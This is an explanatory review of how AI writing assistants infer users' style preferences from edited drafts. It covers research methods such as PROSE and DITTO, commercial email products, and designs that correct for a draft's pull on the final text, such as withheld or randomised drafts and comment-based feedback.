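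In that run, placing the user's texts in the prompt scored −0.71 on PRELUDE's summaries, hardly better than using no preferences at all, although the same method worked very well in PLUME. Edited texts may make poor examples because so much of them comes from the assistant. But Gao and colleagues had found that placing past edits in the prompt reduced editing on summaries by about a fifth, and the simulated user is supposed to revise any unsatisfactory draft until it fits the preferences. The low score is not strong evidence against edited drafts, since Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues do not explain it and it could come from some detail of how they set up the test.

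A better experiment would test the same simulated users, with the same preferences, in two conditions. One copy of PROSE would learn from drafts the users had edited, and another from texts they had written alone. Both would then complete new tasks, and the score would count unwanted features as well as missing ones. Simulated users would make this easy to run, but some of them would have to leave faults uncorrected, since a user who fixes everything leaves little contamination from the draft to measure.

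### Training on demonstrations

PROSE puts what it learns into the prompt. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) had earlier introduced DITTO, which instead trains the model's weights on fewer than ten *demonstrations*. In the strict sense, a demonstration is a text the user wrote independently. DITTO assumes that the user prefers each demonstration to anything the model would write for the same task.

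DITTO first trains the model briefly to imitate the demonstrations. The model then writes its own responses to the same tasks, and DITTO pairs each demonstration with these responses, treating the demonstration as the better one. The model trains on these comparisons with DPO, then writes new responses for the next round. Of the comparisons, 70% pair a demonstration with a response from the current model, 20% pair a demonstration with a response from an earlier version of the model, and 10% pair a later version's response with an earlier one's. A handful of demonstrations can thus produce as many comparisons as the training needs.

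On emails, articles and blog posts by particular authors, DITTO's win rate was on average 11 percentage points higher than that of imitation alone and 18 points higher than that of GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt.

Shaikh and colleagues then tried DITTO with 16 people, and it again did better than the alternatives. But the demonstrations were emails these people had produced by editing GPT-4 drafts rather than writing from scratch. The study shows that DITTO can work with edited drafts, but not that it avoids contamination from them.

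DITTO may be more exposed to contamination than ordinary DPO on edits. DPO gets little signal from a retained feature because the draft and the edited version both have it, but DITTO compares the edited version with new texts by the model, which may not. Suppose one draft happens to open with a joke, the user leaves it in, and the model's new texts have no jokes. The joke distinguishes the preferred text from the rejected ones, so training makes jokes more likely. Shaikh and colleagues did not test for this, but it follows from how DITTO builds its comparisons.

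### What unaided writing costs and leaves out

In PLUME the user writes every text, which would defeat the purpose of a writing assistant. A product would have to ask for a few texts at the start and produce drafts after that. Suppose an email takes 12 minutes to write and 5 minutes to edit from a draft. Writing five emails unaided then takes 35 minutes longer than editing five drafts. If what the assistant learns saves one minute on each later email, the user recovers that time after 35 more emails. People who write many similar emails might accept that, but others would give up before then. Gröner and Chiou expect writing from scratch to worsen users' experience, though they didn't test this.

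A few texts may be enough to infer a user's preferences. In Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' tests of PREDICT, the first example brought the largest improvement. But the users in those tests were simulated and showed all their preferences in every text, while a real person's first email might show only one or two.

Unaided text is also limited by the writer's skill. Someone writing in a second language may want fluent, idiomatic emails but be unable to write them. A parent might love a rhyming story but be bad at rhyming. An assistant that learned only from what these two people wrote would copy the first person's awkward phrasing and never offer the parent rhymes.

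Effort limits unaided text as well, so the absence of a table, for example, is weak evidence that the writer doesn't want one.

The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study usually preferred the model's paragraph to their own, so a system that used their own paragraphs as its target would often produce text they liked less. The model's paragraph would also be the wrong target because of the distortions in it.

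Shaikh and colleagues run into the same difficulty in their theory. They assume that demonstrations come from an expert who writes what the user would rate highest, which leaves no room for improvement. Yet they also prove that DITTO can produce better texts than the demonstrator if, roughly, the demonstrations fall far enough short of the best possible texts and training brings the model close enough to that best. The view that demonstrations fall short fits ordinary writers better, but nobody can check it for a real person, because there is no formula for how much that person likes a text.

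Unlike contamination from a draft, these faults come from the user. An assistant that copies a clumsy opening from an unaided email has at least learned something about that person. Copying the opening also doesn't reinforce it, because the user's next unaided email doesn't start from the assistant's last one.

Developers can avoid the extra work by using texts people have already written. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues point out that methods based on edits don't use these texts. But a person's recent emails may also be edited drafts from an assistant, perhaps a different company's, and the files don't usually record this. Even someone who agrees to write a sample from scratch may ask a chatbot for help. Emails from before the person first used such a tool avoid the problem, but they may be several years old, and the person may have changed jobs and no longer want to write that way.

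## Correcting for the draft when users still edit

Most people who use a writing assistant want it to write the first version, so its developer has to learn mainly from text that a draft has already shaped. The developer can collect some text that users write without a draft, or vary the drafts to measure how much they affect the final text. Other designs give more weight to the words users type, ask users about their preferences, or replace the draft with comments on the user's own writing.

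### What current products learn from

Many email products learn a user's style from that user's sent emails. According to Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026), Gmail can write drafts that match the tone and style of a user's earlier emails. According to Superhuman's *Auto Reminders & Auto Drafts*, the email app Superhuman Mail analyses a sample of recent emails when someone first turns on its AI. The app then keeps learning from the emails the user sends, and Superhuman advises users to edit its drafts so that it learns faster.

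In September 2026 OpenAI added a similar feature, Writing Styles, to ChatGPT Work. It analyzes a user's writing in connected services such as Gmail, Slack and SharePoint. According to Business Today's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now mimic your writing style*, it does not analyze what the user types into ChatGPT.

However, many recent emails may themselves be edited drafts. If an assistant drafts 30 of the 40 emails someone sends each week, about three-quarters of a random sample of their recent emails will be edited drafts.

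A developer could avoid mistaking its assistant's style for the user's by marking every email that began as one of the assistant's drafts and leaving those out. Google does not say on its help page whether it does this, or whether it learns from users' edits. It does let users see which emails and documents the assistant used for a draft. OpenAI has not explained exactly how Writing Styles works, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Teaches ChatGPT To Write Like You* (2026). An email that ChatGPT wrote and the user pasted into Gmail may therefore count as an example of the user's own style.

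The email assistant Fyxer is more open about learning from edits. Its *Work with drafts* says that Fyxer learns whenever a user approves or lightly edits a draft. Fyxer asks users not to rewrite drafts from scratch, because full rewrites "don't give it much to learn from", and recommends replying to at least five drafts at once.

This advice is sensible because a user who changes only "Best regards" to "Thanks" shows clearly what they wanted, whereas a rewrite changes everything at once. But a user who follows the advice will keep more of the assistant's text, and one who works through five drafts in a row may read each less carefully. A full rewrite is probably the closest thing to unaided text in an edit log, so it is the best evidence about features the user normally tolerates.

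Other products rely on stated instructions. Microsoft's *Ask Copilot to make email drafts sound like you* tells Outlook users to think about how they usually write and then type instructions, such as to keep emails short and direct. It doesn't mention learning from edits. According to Microsoft's *Draft an email based on a technical report using Copilot in Outlook*, Copilot can also analyse a user's writing style, so it may not rely on instructions alone.

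Anthropic has let users of its assistant, Claude, create a style by uploading writing samples or describing what they want. It is now converting these styles into "skills", which users turn on and call up with a command, according to Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*. ChatGPT's memory feature can draw on several sources, including past chats, custom instructions and connected apps, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

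Typed instructions avoid the bias of preferences inferred from edits, but people can only describe habits they have noticed. Someone who always opens with an apology may never think to mention it.

### Collecting samples before the first draft

A product can collect a few writing samples during setup. Grammarly, a writing assistant, creates a custom voice from a few examples the user supplies. Writer's *How to set up and use your personal voice profile* describes a separate calibration workflow for creating a voice.

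None of the four causes of retention affects samples the user wrote alone, because there was no draft to retain. Setup takes a few minutes if the user already has suitable texts and much longer if they have to write new ones. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' results with PROSE show that a system can learn from such texts, at least when a model plays the user.

The samples are also useful after the user starts editing drafts. Suppose the system finds headings phrased as questions in most of a user's edited summaries, but the ten summaries the user wrote before installing it have none. The headings probably came from the drafts. PROSE already checks each inferred preference against the user's other texts, and a developer could limit that check to those written without a draft. But the samples get older. If a user's edited emails become more formal than their samples, the system can't determine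 whether the user now wants formality or is tolerating it in the drafts.

A model can also read too much into a short sample. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) uses a prompt that asks a model to list five unique aspects of an author's style, such as tone and sentence structure, and adds the resulting summary to the instructions for later suggestions. A model following this prompt will list five aspects even if the text supports only two.

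Users may also scrutinise a draft less when it sounds like them. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) cites studies in which writers favoured personalised suggestions and came to rely on them too much. Matching a user's tone could therefore make them less likely to correct other aspects of the draft, such as its length or arguments.

### Asking for a few lines first

The assistant could instead ask the user for an opening sentence or three main points before writing each draft. The system then has a record of what the user meant to say on this occasion, which old samples can't provide. That record helps most when a draft changes the user's mind, because it shows what they thought beforehand. Users may also find it easier to notice what the draft omits, since they have just written down what the text should contain.

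Writing first may not make people edit more thoroughly, however, since Röttger and colleagues' participants wrote their own paragraph first and still left most of the model's unchanged. The benefit would have to come from how the system uses the user's lines. For example, if the final text states an opinion more strongly than those lines do, the system could avoid learning the stronger version.

The few lines a user types are better evidence of the content they want than of the style. Their style may be misleading because people write carelessly when they expect an assistant to tidy up. Someone who types "tell sam cant do thurs sorry" isn't asking for emails without capital letters. A few lines are also too short to show much about the length or layout the user prefers.

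Writing a rough outline before seeing a draft takes perhaps a minute per text, and some users already do this voluntarily. For instance, Gmail users can turn a rough outline into a formal email, though Google doesn't disclose whether it learns anything from the outline.

### Withholding some drafts at random

A product could withhold the draft on a random 10% of tasks and record what the user writes. These unaided texts would be recent and, on average, cover the same kinds of task as the edited ones. If 70% of a user's edited summaries have question headings and only 10% of the unaided ones do, the drafts probably account for most of the difference.

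The system has to choose at random which tasks get no draft. If users chose, they might write alone mainly when an email was personal or delicate, and the system would learn a style they don't normally use. Letting users request the missing draft would also skew the sample, because users in a hurry would request it and the remaining unaided texts would come mostly from users with time to spare.

On tasks without a draft, this design avoids retention, whatever its cause. It doesn't undo a lasting change of preference. A user who has come to like question headings may add them unprompted, and the system would correctly record that the user now wants them.

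If writing an email without a draft takes 7 minutes longer than editing one, a user who writes 40 emails a week and gets no draft for four of them would lose 28 minutes. That is a lot to ask every week, but a developer could stop withholding drafts after a month, or withhold them for only one task in fifty.

Baumler and colleagues made a similar comparison to measure the drafts' influence, but they did not train an assistant on the results.

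### Varying the drafts at random

An assistant can measure how its drafts affect the final text, while still giving users a draft every time, by varying the drafts at random. Suppose that for each email, the assistant chooses at random whether to write its draft at 8 or at 4 on the 0-to-10 formality scale, and the system records the formality of the draft and of the final text. After many emails, the final texts average 6.5 when the draft was at 8 and 3.7 when it was at 4.

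Let *k* be the draft's pull, which is how far the final text rises when the draft rises by one point:

*k* = (6.5 − 3.7) / (8 − 4) = 0.7.

Now suppose that the final text is a weighted average of the draft and the user's preference:

final text = *k* × draft + (1 − *k*) × preference.

For the drafts at 8, this gives 6.5 = 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × preference, so

preference = (6.5 − 0.7 × 8) / 0.3 = 3.

The drafts at 4 lead to the same estimate. Averaging the final texts would give 5.1, more than two points too formal. Berzak and colleagues found the same kind of pull toward the draft with their crossed parsers, and here the pull also helps estimate what the user wants. The method works whether users stopped too soon, saved themselves effort or missed something, as long as the result is a steady pull.

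The estimate relies on four assumptions:

- the assistant assigns the drafts at random;
- the pull is linear, so each extra point in the draft has the same effect;
- the pull is equally strong whether the draft is above or below the preference;
- the draft does not change the preference.

Without random assignment, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the user wants 5 for emails to managers and 3 for emails to friends, and the assistant always writes to managers at 8 and to friends at 4. With the same pull as before, the final texts average 7.1 and 3.7. The calculation now gives a pull of 0.85 and a preference of 2, which is lower than the user wants for either group.

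The draft's pull isn't linear for a user who stops editing at the first acceptable level. Someone who accepts anything from 2 to 4 will bring a draft at 8 down to 4 and leave a draft at 4 alone. The final texts average 4 in both cases, so the calculation gives no pull and a preference of 4, although the user would have been just as content with 2. Adding some drafts at 1 would reveal the problem, because the user would raise them only to 2.

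An unequal pull matters when one draft is above the preference and the other is below it. Suppose a user wants a formality of 3 and gets drafts at 5 and 1. They close 30% of the gap when an email is too stiff, but only 10% when it is too casual, because they find formal phrasing hard to produce. The final texts average 4.4 and 1.2, so the estimated preference is 2 instead of 3. For a feature that is either present or absent, such as question headings, the assumption of equal pull is the same as Misra and colleagues' balance equation and fails in the same way.

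The effect of a changing preference depends on how long the change lasts. If each draft shifts what the user wants by a fixed fraction of the gap between their original preference and the draft, and only for that email, the shift becomes part of the estimated pull and the calculation still gives the original preference. If the changes last, the preference moves while the system measures it. For example, if the preference moves 10% of the way towards each final text, the experiment would raise a user's preferred formality from 3 to about 4.5 after ten emails, on average.

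Even when all four assumptions hold, the estimate needs a lot of data. If the lower average had been 4.0 by chance instead of 3.7, the estimated preference would have been 4 instead of 3. With 25 emails at each level, and final texts that typically vary by one point around their average, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.85 points. Drafts at 5 and 1 would reduce that to about 0.47, because the preference lies between them, but the estimate would then assume that drafts pull equally in both directions. The calculation fails for a user who never edits, because a pull of 1 makes it divide by zero.

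Varying the drafts means that the user gets some that are further from their preference than necessary. A developer can limit this by varying one feature at a time, such as the greeting, and by keeping the variation small once they have a rough estimate. The rating experiments that Adomavicius and colleagues reviewed show that researchers can measure a pull in this way, but they did not involve correcting edited text.

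### Giving typed words more weight

When a developer trains a model to imitate final texts, every word normally counts equally. In a 100-word email where the user typed 10 words, 90% of the training weight falls on the assistant's own text. Editing software can record which words the user typed, so the developer can give the retained words less weight. If each retained word counted a tenth as much as a typed one, the 90 retained words would count as 9, and the 10 typed words would make up about 53% of the total.

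Reducing the influence of text that users left unchanged requires no extra work from them. It discounts text they overlooked or didn't think worth changing, but also text they kept because they liked it. A developer could distinguish these cases better by giving more weight to retained features that the user could easily have changed.

The words a user types only partly show their preferences. A user who deletes every question heading types nothing, so the developer also needs to compare the final text with the draft, as DPO does. Some typed words, such as a laboratory result, are facts and don't express a preference. Others may continue the draft's ideas, as Bhat and colleagues' analysis suggests, so learning from typed words does little to correct for the draft's effect on users' views.

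Giving no weight to the words a user keeps from the draft seems unwise, since a similar step made the dialogue model in *TD-DPO* more repetitive. But the best weight for a person's edited emails could be quite different from the best weight for that model.

### Asking the user to confirm a preference

If a preference may have come from the system's own drafts, the system can ask the user about it. A question such as "Do you want question headings in your summaries?" points out a feature the user may have missed, and answering with one click is much less work than reorganising the text. But asking doesn't separate a long-held preference from one the user took from a draft, since the user would say yes to both.

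Some products already let users inspect what the system has inferred. Grammarly's *Introducing voice features* describes a voice profile that Grammarly updates continuously as the user writes, with separate versions for documents and messages. A user who disagrees with a trait can click on it and choose "No, remove it". Grammarly doesn't say in that piece whether AI text the user has accepted counts towards the profile.

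Fyxer writes style instructions from a new user's recent sent emails and advises the user to review the instructions. Its advice for experienced users is to review them again after sending 20 to 30 of its drafts. GhostWriter, a research system described in *AI Personalization Paradox*, learns a writer's style automatically and also lets the writer mark examples of style by hand.

Letting users correct a profile gives weaker evidence of their preferences than asking them a question they have to answer. If a trait stays in the profile until someone removes it, a user who never opens the profile seems to approve of everything in it, just as a user who sends a draft unread seems to approve of the draft. A system could instead treat each trait as unconfirmed until the user answers a question about it.

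The answer may also depend on how the system asks. People in Wu's experiment rarely objected to a false record of their choices, and users might similarly agree with "You like question headings" because it sounds like a finding about them. Showing users two short versions in random order, with an option for no preference, would put less pressure on them to agree.

A developer could measure this tendency to agree by sometimes asking users about a trait it has no evidence for. If users confirm 80% of the inferred traits they have but also 60% of those they don't, a yes is weak evidence. A trait with a 50% chance of being right would rise to only 57% after the user confirmed it.

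Each question takes a few seconds, but frequent ones would annoy people who installed the assistant to save time. The system could ask only about features that appear in both its drafts and the final texts but never in anything the user wrote alone.

### Offering comments instead of replacement text

An assistant can also leave the writing to the user and comment on the result. In *AnchoredAI*, Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with an ordinary chatbot. They use "anchoring" to mean attaching a comment to the passage it concerns, not the psychological tendency to stay close to a starting point.

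The researchers recruited 22 university students, who used Microsoft Word to revise essays from an American college admissions test. The essays were all of average quality, with noticeable faults. Each student revised two essays with the chatbot and two with attached comments, and had eight minutes for each. With each interface, one task was to improve grammar, word choice and style, and the other was to improve the argument and organisation. The chatbot's responses averaged about 300 words, while the comment interface produced about 14 or 15 comments per task, each about 29 words long.

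| Measure | Chatbot | Attached comments |
|---|---|---|
| Words per paste, language task | 199.1 | 35.2 |
| Words per paste, organisation task | 185.8 | 68.9 |
| Share of the essay changed, language task | 22.5% | 6.8% |
| Agreement with being the main contributor | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Agreement with having been in control | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Mental demand | 51.8 | 80.7 |
| Effort | 41.4 | 73.0 |

Students pasted about as often with either interface, but pasted much less text each time when they had comments. One student had pasted the chatbot's whole revised essay after reading it over, but said small suggestions made them think about each change. For the organisation task, the amount of the essay that changed did not differ reliably between the two interfaces.

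The comments took more effort but hardly any more time, perhaps because of the eight-minute limit. Lou and colleagues consider the extra effort worthwhile because it keeps writers involved. They also conclude that the revisions were of comparable quality, but they report no quality scores. They report only that students rated their own performance about the same. Students may have made smaller changes in the language task because they avoided needless rewriting, or because they corrected fewer faults.

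The experiment did not test whether a system could infer preferences from the revisions. The students were also revising other people's essays, so they had less reason to care about the style than someone writing to a friend.

In a real product, the system would record the user's original text, each comment, and how the user responded to it. Most of the final wording would be the user's own, so the features they kept would be much better evidence of their preferences. An ignored comment would still be ambiguous, because the user may have disagreed with it or not bothered to act on it. Comments can also introduce ideas, so the assistant could still change the user's views.

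The main drawback is having to write the first version. This suits a student who needs practice or an author who enjoys writing, but not a clinician with 20 notes to finish. Products can weaken the benefit by making comments too easy to accept. Outlook's coaching feature suggests improvements to an email the user has written, but Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook* describes an option to apply all the suggestions at once. A user who takes that option may again be sending wording that the assistant chose.
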